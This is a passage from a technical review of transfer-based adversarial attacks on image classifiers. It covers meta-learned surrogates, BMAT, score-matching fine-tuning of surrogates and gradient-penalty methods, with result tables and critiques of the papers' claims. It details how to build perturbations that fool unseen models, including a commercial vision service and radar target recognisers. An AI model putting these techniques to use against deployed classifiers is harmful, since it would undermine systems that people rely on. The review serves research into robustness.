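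The results on defended targets are harder to trust. The 2021 preprint reports success rates of 96.5% against the adversarially trained ResNet-34 and 97.1% against the adversarially trained SeResNet-50, but the conference version reports 56.1% and 58.8%. The preprint's defended targets had only a weak, one-step form of adversarial training, which may explain the near-perfect rates. FAST is the better test because it is a public model that other researchers can also attack, and the trained surrogate beats momentum by only one point on it. Hardly anything the surrogate learned from its eight undefended supervising models works on a properly defended network.

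### One supervising model on ImageNet

Eight supervising models are a luxury. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues also trained surrogates with just one, this time using a ResNet-19 and testing on 5,000 validation images that all the models classified correctly. Their strongest baseline was SI-NI-TIDIM, a combined attack that uses momentum along with rescaled, resized and shifted copies of the image. It ran directly on the supervising model, whereas the trained surrogate again faced plain PGD. Success rates in per cent:

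| Supervising model | Method | Inception-V3 | Inception-V4 | Inception-ResNet-V2 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-V3 | Defended Inception-ResNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Trained surrogate | – | 90.9 | 87.3 | 74.1 | 67.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception-V3 | SI-NI-TIDIM | – | 79.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 58.1 | 37.0 |
| Inception-V4 | Trained surrogate | 87.3 | – | 84.7 | 73.1 | 61.7 | 29.0 |
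| Inception-V4 | SI-NI-TIDIM | 82.5 | – | 76.1 | 69.1 | 61.3 | 43.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | Trained surrogate | 44.7 | 41.7 | – | 57.9 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | SI-NI-TIDIM | 79.6 | 78.5 | – | 71.0 | 63.1 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Trained surrogate | 70.7 | 77.5 | 62.8 | – | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-152 | SI-NI-TIDIM | 75.1 | 71.8 | 67.3 | – | 66.0 | 54.9 |

The defended models were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other networks to the training images. A second defended Inception-V3 brought the number of targets to six for each supervising model, making 24 pairs of supervising model and target. The trained surrogate beat every baseline in 10 of those pairs.

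That result is weaker than the paper's prose suggests. Qin and colleagues report their gains as relative percentages, and for Inception-V3 they compare against FIA, a baseline that attacks the features a network relies on most. On Inception-V4, FIA reached 69.0% and their method reached 90.9%, which they report as an improvement of "about 31.7%". The gain is 21.9 percentage points over FIA and 11.3 over SI-NI-TIDIM. The largest improvement in the same list, 131.1%, is a rise from 29.3% to 67.7% on the defended Inception-V3, where SI-NI-TIDIM reached 58.1%.

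Still, SI-NI-TIDIM adds several improvements to the attack on an ordinary model, and the trained surrogate often matches it without any. Momentum alone, run on the ordinary Inception-V3, fooled Inception-V4 38.1% of the time. Improved attacks can also be run on trained surrogates. IR fooled Inception-V4 33.6% of the time when run on Inception-V3 and 95.5% when run on the surrogate trained against Inception-V3. With IR and the better of two backbones for Inception-ResNet-V2, the trained surrogates beat every baseline in 16 of the 24 pairs.

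The surrogate trained against Inception-ResNet-V2 fooled Inception-V3 only 44.7% of the time, less than the 53.2% achieved by running the momentum attack directly on Inception-ResNet-V2. Qin and colleagues suspect that the surrogate's architecture, ResNet-19, was ill suited to learning to attack this model. When they switched to a simplified Inception network, which resembles Inception-ResNet-V2 more closely, success rose from 44.7% to 64.3% on Inception-V3 and from 57.9% to 76.0% on ResNet-152. The Inception-V3 result was still 15 points below that of SI-NI-TIDIM.

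Their explanation is that the new backbone converged more easily. But both surrogates' examples fooled Inception-ResNet-V2, the model that supervised them, 98.0% of the time. The first surrogate learned an attack too specific to that model, which looks like overfitting to a single supervisor. If so, an attacker with only one supervising model can't tell from the training loss whether a surrogate will transfer well, because the success rate on the supervising model is near its ceiling either way.

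### Several supervising models

One remedy is to add more supervising models, so that a trick that works on only one of them is rewarded less. With ResNet-152 as the only supervising model, the success rate was 70.7% against Inception-V3 and 56.3% against the defended Inception-ResNet-V2. With ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, the rates were 90.4% and 79.0%. The best baseline using the same three models reached 86.5% and 60.8%. That attack combines momentum with extra weight on the gradients that flow through skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers.

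Qin and colleagues tested three such groups against seven targets each, and the trained surrogate beat every baseline in 17 of the 21 pairs. Three of the four exceptions were on ResNet-101. Every group contained a ResNet with a similar architecture, and ordinary ensembles already fooled ResNet-101 up to 98.7% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The trained surrogate's advantage was largest on the defended targets. When only ResNet-50 and Inception-V1 supervised the training, its success rate against the defended Inception-ResNet-V2 was 55.1%, compared with 33.8% for the best baseline. However, this comparison omits SI-NI-TIDIM, the baseline that most often beat the method when a single model supervised the training.

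### How new were the targets?

Testing a surrogate on models it was not trained against is harder than testing it on its own supervisors, and how much harder depends on how different the two sets are. Among the CIFAR-10 targets, MobileNet-V3 is the successor of two supervising models, and the adversarially trained ResNet-34 and SeResNet-50 share their architectures with two others. ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet are from new families, and the surrogate did very well on both. On ImageNet, the surrogate trained against two ResNets and a DenseNet transferred to Inception networks, which have a different design. But every target in the main tables is a convolutional network, and Qin and colleagues cover vision transformers only in an appendix. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary convolutional surrogates transferred worst to transformers, so success on ShuffleNet is weak evidence that a surrogate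 will transfer to transformers.

Qin and colleagues also monitored success on the target models during training. This does no harm unless the results were used to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. In that case, the targets became part of the training, and the reported rates overstate success against a truly hidden model. It is somewhat reassuring that Qin and colleagues kept both coefficients at 0.01 in all the experiments and that they also tuned the baselines for their best performance, which works against their own method.

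The paper openly reports that one choice, the change of backbone for Inception-ResNet-V2, was based on target results. ResNet-19 was replaced because the surrogate did badly on the targets, which could not be seen from its 98.0% success rate on the supervising model. A real attacker who saw only that rate would have kept the worse surrogate, so 44.7% is the more realistic figure on Inception-V3, unless the attacker had held back another model to test on.

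The baselines don't include a slightly robust surrogate like those of Springer and colleagues, so these results don't show how much of the gain requires meta-learning. Third-party tests of trained surrogates came later.

### Meta-learning without a trained surrogate

*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator of perturbations rather than a surrogate, and uses an ordinary classifier as a stand-in for the target. The attack then sends the target up to 10,000 queries per image and fine-tunes both the generator and the stand-in on the responses, so it is not query-free.

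The second is closer to the Meta-Transfer Attack. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) presents BMAT, which also puts one optimisation inside another and changes the surrogate's weights. But BMAT's outer optimisation looks for a good starting point for the attack, in the form of an initial perturbation δ learned for the images at hand. PGD usually starts from the original image or a random point near it.

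Let φ be the perturbation as the attack develops it, ω the surrogate's weights, and $P$ a second model that judges the result. With the signs turned round so that the attacker maximises, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ L_P\big(x+\phi^*(\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \phi^*(\delta)\approx\arg\max_{\phi}\min_{\omega}\big[L(\omega,x+\phi,y)+\tau L(\omega,x,y)\big]\ \text{ from }\ \phi=\delta$$

In the inner problem, BMAT updates the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss and the weights to lower it, while the term with τ keeps the surrogate accurate on the unaltered image. This amounts to a few steps of adversarial training on the images under attack. Each round ends by adjusting δ so that the resulting perturbation is more effective against $P$. BMAT restores the original weights before the next round, so it does not produce an improved surrogate. After two or three rounds, an ordinary attack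 starts from the learned δ.

Liu and colleagues work out how δ should change without unrolling. They use the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of an optimum without needing the steps that led to it, and solve the resulting linear system approximately. This saves memory, but the justification is loose. The theorem describes an optimum that shifts when δ changes, whereas δ here is only the starting point of the search and does not appear in the function being optimised, so an exact optimum would not depend on it. Liu and colleagues say that φ* stands for the outcome of a few steps and that the formula is idealised, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

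In the main experiments on ImageNet the surrogate was ResNet-50 and the judge $P$ was Inception-V3. In another version, $P$ was ResNet-50 again with randomly varied weights, so that the attacker needed no second architecture. With PGD as the underlying attack, the success rates in per cent were:

| Target model | PGD | BMAT, judged by Inception-V3 | BMAT, judged by varied ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
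| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 13.64 | 20.12 | 17.10 |
| MobileNet | 36.58 | 47.52 | 63.16 |
| SENet | 16.84 | 24.06 | 25.98 |
| ViT | 4.22 | 5.76 | 4.28 |
| Visformer | 11.04 | 15.46 | 14.28 |
| Swin | 12.80 | 16.28 | 15.68 |

The last three targets are transformers. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 23.28% over 24 combinations with existing attacks, but this is again a relative figure. No rate in their table rises by more than about 15 points, and most gains are in single digits. On ViT, the gain over PGD is a point and a half with Inception-V3 as the judge and almost nothing without it. Running PGD for longer is not an alternative, since it averaged about 13.7% over all ten targets with 40 steps, barely more than the 13.4% with ten.

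Compared with a stronger baseline, momentum with random resizing, the single-architecture version raised the average over all ten targets from 39.53% to 46.53%. It made almost no difference on transformers, where the two rates were 27.60% and 28.13%. When Liu and colleagues also let the surrogate's weights keep adapting during the final attack, the average rose to 49.25% and the transformer rate to 30.67%. This attack took about 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.35 for the baseline, and used more than three times as much memory.

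So the brief adversarial training seems to help most on transformers, and a separate experiment on semantic segmentation supports this. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image, and the usual score is the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, so a lower score means a better attack. With FCN, a convolutional network, as the surrogate, learning the starting point alone lowered the scores of the other convolutional targets but raised that of SETR, a transformer, from 38.75 to 40.07. Adding weight adaptation lowered SETR's score to 38.35 but made the attack slightly weaker on the convolutional targets. Springer and colleagues had found a similar difference in image classification, where transformer targets needed more adversarial training of the surrogate than convolutional targets did.

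## 2022: fine-tuning the surrogate's gradients toward the data distribution

In the Meta-Transfer Attack, the surrogate learns from supervising models, and if there is only one, it may learn an attack that works on few other models. Zhu and colleagues dropped the supervising models in 2022. Their distribution-relevant attack fine-tunes an ordinary classifier on labelled training images. An extra term in the loss turns the classifier's input gradient toward the direction in which images of a class become more common. The attacker then runs PGD on the fine-tuned classifier as usual.

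### Pushing an image out of its class

Two classifiers trained on ImageNet learn from the same photographs, even if their architectures are very different. Both do well on new photographs that resemble those and tend to do badly on images that don't. Zhu and colleagues therefore hypothesise that moving an image away from the distribution of its class will mislead every model trained on that distribution. For a targeted attack, they move the image into the distribution of another class, so that all the models classify it as that class. An ordinary attack only lowers one surrogate's probability for the correct label, and there is no particular reason why that should affect a different model.

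To push an image out of its class, the attacker has to know which way is out. Let $p_D(x\mid y)$ be the density of images $x$ within class $y$, high for typical members and low for odd ones. The gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_x \log p_D(x\mid y),$$

is called the score. It has one number for each pixel value and points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, the score is simply μ − x, which is positive to the left of the mean, negative to the right and zero at the mean itself.

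Some generative models produce images with the score by Langevin sampling. They start from any image and repeat the step

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p_D(x_{t-1}\mid y) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\;\eta_t$$

where α is a small step size and $\eta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The score pulls the image toward typical members of the class, and the noise stops it from settling on the single most typical one. With small enough steps, and enough of them, the result is a random draw from the class. With the sign of the score reversed, the same steps carry an image out of the class.

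An untargeted attack already takes similar steps, repeatedly subtracting $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the gradient of the log-probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label. If this gradient matched the score, the attack would be Langevin sampling with the gradient step reversed, and a targeted attack would be ordinary Langevin sampling from the target class. The correspondence is rough, because PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient and adds no noise after its random start.

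### Deriving the loss

Zhu and colleagues measure the mismatch by the average squared distance between the two gradients:

$$D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_x\log p_D(x\mid y)\Big\|^2$$

Nobody knows the score of ImageNet, so an attacker cannot compute this directly. Score matching, a method for fitting generative models, gets around the problem. Write $g$ for the surrogate's gradient and $s$ for the score, and expand the square:

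$$D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[g\cdot s]+\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on the surrogate's weights, so it makes no difference to the training. The first term involves only the surrogate. That leaves the middle one, where the unknown score still appears. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so when the expectation weights each image by its density, the density cancels:

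$$\mathbb{E}[g\cdot s\mid y]=\int g\cdot\frac{\nabla_x p_D(x\mid y)}{p_D(x\mid y)}\,p_D(x\mid y)\,dx=\int g\cdot\nabla_x p_D(x\mid y)\,dx$$

Integration by parts, one pixel value at a time, now moves the derivative from the density to $g$. This produces a boundary term, which vanishes if the density falls to zero far from the data, and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[g\cdot s\mid y]=-\int p_D(x\mid y)\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,dx$$

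Here $\nabla_x^2$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and tr is its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Since the middle term carries a factor of −2, the minus signs cancel and the loss becomes

$$L_{DCG}=\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The score no longer appears, so the attacker needs only the classifier and labelled images. The boundary assumption is somewhat loose for photographs, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and are often exactly 0 or 1.

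Computing the trace exactly still takes a number of backward passes proportional to the number of pixel values, which is over 150,000 here. Zhu and colleagues instead use Hutchinson's estimator, which draws a random vector $v$ whose components are uncorrelated with mean square 1 and computes $v^{\mathrm T}Av$. On average, this equals the trace of the matrix $A$. For a two-by-two matrix with $a$ and $c$ on the diagonal and $b$ in the other two places, the vector (1, 1) gives $a+c+2b$ and the vector (1, −1) gives $a+c-2b$, so their average is the trace, $a+c$. One random vector per image is enough in practice, and each requires only a few backward passes regardless of image size.

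The full objective adds this to the ordinary classification loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\; L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda L_{DCG},\qquad \lambda=6$$

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned publicly available classifiers for 20 epochs on the ImageNet training set, the same data the classifiers were first trained on. The learning rate was 0.001 and dropped to a tenth of that at epoch 10. For ResNet-50, one epoch took eight hours on a Tesla V100 graphics card, so fine-tuning takes about 160 hours, nearly a week. The attacker does this only once and can then use the surrogate to attack any number of images.

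### Why a perfect classifier does not minimise the loss

The following one-dimensional example does not come from Zhu and colleagues. Suppose an "image" is a single number $x$. Members of class +1 follow a bell curve around +1, members of class −1 follow one around −1, both with variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The best possible classifier outputs the true posterior, the actual probability of each class given $x$. For class +1 the gradients are:

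| x | Gradient of the true log-posterior | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.036 | −1 |

The two agree at $x=0$, halfway between the classes. At $x=2$ they point in opposite directions. Moving further right makes class +1 slightly more certain, because class −1 is even further away, but it also leads away from typical members of class +1. Bayes' rule gives the size of the gap:

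$$\nabla_x\log p_D(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p_D(y\mid x)+\nabla_x\log p_D(x)$$

The last term describes how common $x$ is overall, whatever its class. It is 0 at $x=0$ and about −1.036 at $x=2$. A perfect classifier does not include this term, because how common an input is does not affect which class it belongs to. The extra loss therefore pulls a perfect classifier away from the true posterior and makes it less confident about unusual members of a class.

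No classifier can match the scores exactly either. At $x=2$ the score is −1 for class +1 and −3 for class −1, so both probabilities would have to rise as $x$ falls, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Fine-tuning can only reach a compromise, which the classification loss also affects.

Fine-tuning lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 61.06%, though this loss hardly matters to the attacker. The example makes such a drop plausible but does not imply one, because its two classes are symmetrical and the boundary between them would stay at 0. ImageNet's thousand classes have no such symmetry.

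The example also shows a gap in the hypothesis, because moving an input out of its class's distribution is not enough to cause a mistake. An attacker who starts at $x=2$ and moves against the score goes right, and at $x=5$ the input is far outside the distribution of class +1. But the true posterior for class +1 is 99.995% there, so a good classifier would be more confident in the correct label than it was at $x=2$. An attacker who moved against the gradient of the posterior would go left and cross the boundary. The hypothesis depends on how real networks behave on unusual images, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

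### Untargeted attacks

Zhu and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, with the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. They compared it with attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, including SGM, which gives more weight to gradients that flow through skip connections, and IR, which Qin and colleagues had also used. The success rates in per cent were:

| Target model | PGD | SGM | IR | PGD on the fine-tuned surrogate |
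|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.00 | 82.72 | 82.46 | 98.26 |
| ResNet-152 | 61.26 | 88.40 | 85.24 | 99.24 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.62 | 83.56 | 84.35 | 99.56 |
| DenseNet-201 | 53.56 | 80.34 | 82.10 | 99.28 |
| SENet-154 | 24.78 | 61.30 | 64.20 | 93.92 |
| Inception-V3 | 20.86 | 53.72 | 54.60 | 95.56 |
| Inception-V4 | 21.96 | 49.83 | 51.05 | 92.66 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 17.60 | 42.86 | 46.78 | 92.56 |
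| ViT-B/16 | 3.82 | 18.82 | 17.76 | 58.46 |

The average success rate against the eight convolutional targets is about 96.4% with the fine-tuned surrogate, compared with 38.6% for plain PGD and 68.8% for IR on the ordinary surrogate. The transformer is harder to fool, but the fine-tuned surrogate's success rate is still more than three times that of the best baseline. These gains are very large, given that the attack itself is unchanged.

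The choice of surrogate also matters much less after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, success rates against SENet-154 ranged from 24.78% to 40.60% across two ResNets and two DenseNets. Afterward, they ranged from 92.98% to 96.24%. Against ViT-B/16, the fine-tuned surrogates reached between 52.08% and 58.46%.

(The paper gives two sets of baselines for DenseNet-121. Plain PGD on that surrogate fooled SENet-154 31.46% of the time in the main comparison and 23.46% in a later one. The gap is small next to the 94.80% that the fine-tuned version reached in both.)

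The gain depends on what the fine-tuning optimises. Zhu and colleagues also tested three ResNet-50s that other methods had fine-tuned for better classification, with accuracies between 77.53% and 80.67%. PGD examples computed on these models fooled Inception-V3 between 16.48% and 27.72% of the time, close to the original's 20.86%. Examples from the most accurate of the three transferred worse than the original's to four of the five targets.

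Improved attacks add little to the fine-tuned surrogate's success rate, and some lower it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-ResNet-V2 as the target, random resizing raised the rate from 92.56% to 94.02%, while momentum lowered it to 91.78%. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, SGM lowered it from 92.24% to 70.22%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that attacks that alter the gradient undo part of its match with the score.

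The results also hold on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs collected after the original dataset. The fine-tuned ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled Inception-ResNet-V2 98.14% of the time. Plain PGD succeeded 52.45% of the time, about three times its rate on the original validation images, probably because the ImageNet-V2 count includes photographs that the target misclassified without any attack.

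### Targeted attacks

Under this hypothesis, targeted attacks should also benefit, because a gradient that points toward the target class's distribution should add features that any model would recognise. Zhu and colleagues perturbed an image of a tree frog toward the class "corn", using an enlarged budget of 32/255. The perturbation showed recognisable corn, whereas the one from ordinary PGD looked like noise.

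For the main targeted experiment they went back to 16/255, used 300 steps and averaged over ten target classes. The baselines include Simple, an iterative attack designed for targeted use, and TTP, which trains a separate generator for every target class. Success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, in per cent:

| Target model | PGD | Simple | TTP | PGD on the fine-tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
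| VGG19 | 1.42 | 70.77 | 81.11 | 87.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.68 | 57.78 | 83.68 | 94.23 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.16 | 59.64 | 83.58 | 93.85 |
| SqueezeNet | 2.05 | 7.92 | 58.02 | 85.18 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.36 | 6.84 | 54.18 | 92.14 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.60 | 15.50 | 46.47 | 75.93 |

The lead over TTP is modest when the target resembles the surrogate but large when it doesn't. One fine-tuned surrogate also covers every ImageNet class, whereas TTP would need a thousand generators. Fine-tuning improved VGG19, which has no skip connections, even more as a surrogate. Before fine-tuning, ordinary PGD on VGG19 produced the chosen label in another model less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the success rates to between 70.58% and 87.25%.

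Slight adversarial training is a competing method that takes less compute. In a targeted experiment by Springer and colleagues, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1 reached a 73.1% success rate against Inception-V3, although they used a more elaborate attack.

### Targets with the same architecture and different training

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the target's architecture fixed at ResNet-50 and varied how it had been trained. One target had learned from AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image. Another had learned from Stylized ImageNet, where paintings supply the textures of the photographs so that the network has to rely on shape. Four more had adversarial training with small training budgets, two of them measured by the ℓ2 norm and two by ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel (presumably on the scale of 0 to 255). Untargeted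 success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, in per cent:

| Training of the target | PGD | Momentum | SGM | PGD on the fine-tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 39.64 | 64.32 | 72.58 | 98.34 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 34.44 | 56.98 | 49.72 | 98.08 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 = 0.05 | 24.38 | 61.78 | 58.12 | 98.70 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 = 0.1 | 12.74 | 46.38 | 37.02 | 98.54 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ = 0.5 | 3.64 | 27.52 | 9.34 | 88.90 |
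| Adversarial, ℓ∞ = 1 | 2.88 | 17.88 | 5.40 | 63.16 |

For the last target, Zhu and colleagues' method reached 63.16%, more than three times the 17.88% of momentum, the best baseline. They compare their result with SGM's 5.40% instead. The improvement does not depend on the surrogate and target sharing an architecture, since the fine-tuned DenseNet-121 fooled the same target 66.62% of the time. However, results on this target varied more from one surrogate to another than they did on undefended targets, and DenseNet-201 reached only 33.10%.

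All four adversarially trained targets are lightly defended. Success was more than a third lower against the ℓ∞ = 1 target than against the ℓ2 = 0.1 target, and targeted success against the ℓ∞ = 1 target was only 24.22%. A properly defended network, trained against changes several times as large, would presumably be more resistant.

### How much of the gain comes from smoothing?

The experiments establish that adversarial examples made with the fine-tuned surrogates transfer very well, but it is much less clear that they transfer because the surrogates' gradients resemble the score.

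The first term of the loss penalizes the size of the input gradient. Because the usual classification loss is $L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, its gradient has the same length as the gradient of the log-probability. Penalizing this length is a standard way to smooth a network, and smoother surrogates tend to transfer better whether or not they were designed with the data distribution in mind. The score-matching derivation may therefore be a new way to derive a known method.

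Minimising the second term, however, means making the trace of $\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta$ as negative as possible. The loss $L$ has the opposite sign, so the trace of its Hessian becomes more positive, and the loss curves upward more steeply around each training image. In the one-dimensional example, the true log-posterior at the class mean has a slope of 0.238 and a second derivative of −0.42. Matching the score would require a slope of 0 and a second derivative of −1, which is a smaller gradient at the mean but more curvature around it.

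Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, describe the distribution-relevant attack as smoothing the surrogate by minimising Hessian-vector products. This overlooks that the minimised quantity can be negative, so minimising it does not necessarily bring it close to zero, and here it increases the total curvature.

The surrogate could still be smoother by Zhang and colleagues' measure, the dominant eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, one for each of the 150,528 pixel values. If each were 0.01, the trace would be about 1,505, but the dominant eigenvalue would be only 0.01. The second term can therefore raise the trace while the dominant eigenvalue falls. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the dominant eigenvalue or train a surrogate with either term alone.

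Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing their explanation when they vary λ. With a negative λ, fine-tuning increased the distance between the surrogate's gradient and the score, and transfer dropped sharply. With a positive λ, transfer improved up to a point, then declined. They take this as support for their explanation. But a negative λ reverses both terms, so fine-tuning also favors large input gradients. The same result would therefore be expected if only smoothing mattered.

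They offer two further pieces of evidence. First, a detector of out-of-distribution images flagged adversarial examples from fine-tuned surrogates more often than those from ordinary PGD. But the detector uses a classifier's outputs, so an attack may set it off just by disturbing those outputs more strongly. Second, the perturbations that different surrogates produce for the same image have a correlation of around zero with ordinary PGD, but a clearly positive one when the surrogates are fine-tuned. This fits the idea of a shared direction that belongs to the data. However, both surrogates in each pair had the same fine-tuning, so the agreement might come from the training method. Agreement with an ordinary target's gradient would be better evidence.

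### A surrogate trained with the gradient penalty alone

The experiment that Zhu and colleagues left out exists in a different form. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, fine-tuned pretrained classifiers for ten epochs with one of two penalties. The first, LRS-1, uses the objective

$$L(x,y)+\lambda_1\big\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\big\|^2$$

which is the distribution-relevant objective without its trace term. The second, LRS-2, penalises the size of the Hessian instead, so it suppresses curvature in either direction. LRS-F combines them. None of the three has anything to do with matching a data distribution. The rationale is that a flatter loss around an adversarial example makes the example less dependent on the details of one model.

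Wu and colleagues avoid second derivatives by comparing losses at two nearby points, the image $x$ and $x+hd$, where $d$ contains the signs of the gradient and $h$ is a small step:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\right)^2$$

Strictly, the right-hand side approaches the square of the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, while the left-hand side is the sum of their squares. Both penalise large gradients, so the comparison with the first term of $L_{DCG}$ holds qualitatively, though not exactly.

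CIFAR-10 allows the closest comparison, because both groups attacked a VGG19 with a perturbation budget of 4/255:

| Fine-tuning | Surrogate | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRS-1 | DenseNet | 29.79 | 55.97 | 26.2 |
| LRS-2 | DenseNet | 29.79 | 59.86 | 30.1 |
| LRS-F | DenseNet | 29.79 | 65.16 | 35.4 |
| Distribution-relevant | ResNet-18 | 43.49 | 61.97 | 18.5 |

The plain gradient penalty produced a larger gain than the distribution-relevant loss. This does not prove that the penalty is better, because the surrogates and starting points differ, but it provides no evidence that the trace term or the score adds any benefit on CIFAR-10.

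On ImageNet, the reported results favor the distribution-relevant attack instead. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LRS-1 raised success against Inception-V3 from 15.60% to 42.01% and LRS-F raised it to 50.10%, while Zhu and colleagues report 95.56%. Against VGG19, LRS-1 raised success from 39.22% to 76.02%, while Zhu and colleagues report 98.26%. But the two sets of experiments can't have used the same conditions. Plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 29.18% of the time for Wu and colleagues and 61.26% for Zhu and colleagues, which suggests that Wu and colleagues used a smaller perturbation budget or a weaker attack. How much of the gap would remain under equal conditions is unknown. Wu and colleagues' ImageNet table compares LRS with seven attacks, but not with the distribution-relevant attack.

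Their results also raise a puzzle about the trace term. Where the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tables allow a model-by-model comparison, LRS-2, which suppresses curvature, beat LRS-1 on every target except the surrogate itself. If less curvature is better, a term that rewards upward curvature should hurt transfer. Either the gradient penalty accounts for the distribution-relevant attack's success and the trace term reduces it, or a loss shaped like a bowl around typical images gives the attack a better direction than a flat one does. Training a ResNet-50 for the same 20 epochs with the first term alone would largely settle the question.

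Smoothness may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared penalties on the input gradient with methods that work on the weights, such as sharpness-aware minimisation. The input penalties made surrogates smoother, faster and more reliably, but those surrogates did not always transfer better. A loss that turns gradients toward a feature of the shared data could plausibly improve gradient similarity, the other factor in Zhang and colleagues' account, and so explain a gain beyond smoothing. Zhu and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it.

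The distribution-relevant attack also outperforms Chen and colleagues' own attack on convolutional targets, by a wide margin on Inception-V3, but only matches it on the transformer, ViT-B/16. Chen and colleagues' attack adjusts the surrogate's weights while it builds each adversarial example, aims for a flatter loss and uses no training images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same budget and ten steps, it fooled Inception-V3 79.1% of the time and ViT-B/16 59.0%. The two groups used different test images, but their baselines with momentum were fairly close, at 32.8% and 39.08% on Inception-V3 and 11.7% and 13.34% on ViT-B/16. Against the transformer, flattening the loss may therefore work as well as a week of fine-tuning toward the score. Chen and colleagues' attack takes more compute per image, because it also averages gradients over 20 random points near the image at every step.

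### Dependence on the training data

The distribution-relevant attack does not need supervising models, but it still needs data from the target's distribution. The surrogate's gradients approximate the score of whatever images the attacker has, and in the main experiments these were the ImageNet training images that the target models were also trained on. Chen and colleagues list the need for such data and the time fine-tuning takes as limitations of all methods that fine-tune the surrogate on extra data.

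Adversarial examples can transfer much less often when the surrogate and target are trained on different kinds of data. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that recognise vehicles in radar images, a military setting where an attacker is unlikely to have the defender's recordings but may be able to simulate them. The dataset contained 1,345 pairs, each a measured image and a computer-generated counterpart. Against eleven target models trained on the measured images, PGD succeeded 51.87% of the time on average when the surrogate, a ResNet-18, was trained on the same images, and 24.97% when it was trained on the simulated ones. The success rate of a stronger attack, which blurs the gradient, fell from 78.67% to 42.50%.

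That experiment used ordinary surrogates, so it does not measure how the distribution-relevant attack would perform. The attack might weaken more than others, because it deliberately fits the surrogate to the attacker's own data, or less, if the features it finds are common to both datasets. The closest thing to a test is an experiment on Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. Untargeted examples from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for ordinary PGD, and targeted examples succeeded 48.6% of the time, compared with 8.2%.

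### Changing the architecture's settings instead of the weights

Yao Zhu, first author on the distribution-relevant attack, also co-wrote *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, which uses score matching differently. It starts from the observation that adding a little Gaussian noise to some images is enough to fool several different models. Adversarial examples made from those images also transfer much better, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The proposed explanation is that these images lie in low-density regions of the data distribution, where no model had enough examples to learn from.

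The resulting method, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, adjusts settings of the surrogate's architecture without changing its weights. In a ResNet, each block adds the output of a residual module to the signal from the skip connection. Peng and colleagues report learning from the attack that the ratio between these two parts strongly affects both accuracy and transfer.

Peng and colleagues make an adjustment of this kind in their own attack on radar classifiers. If $f_i(x)$ is the signal that enters block $i$ and $g_i$ is the residual module, the modified block computes

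$$f_{i+1}(x)=f_i(x)+\xi\,g_i(f_i(x)),\qquad 0<\xi<1$$

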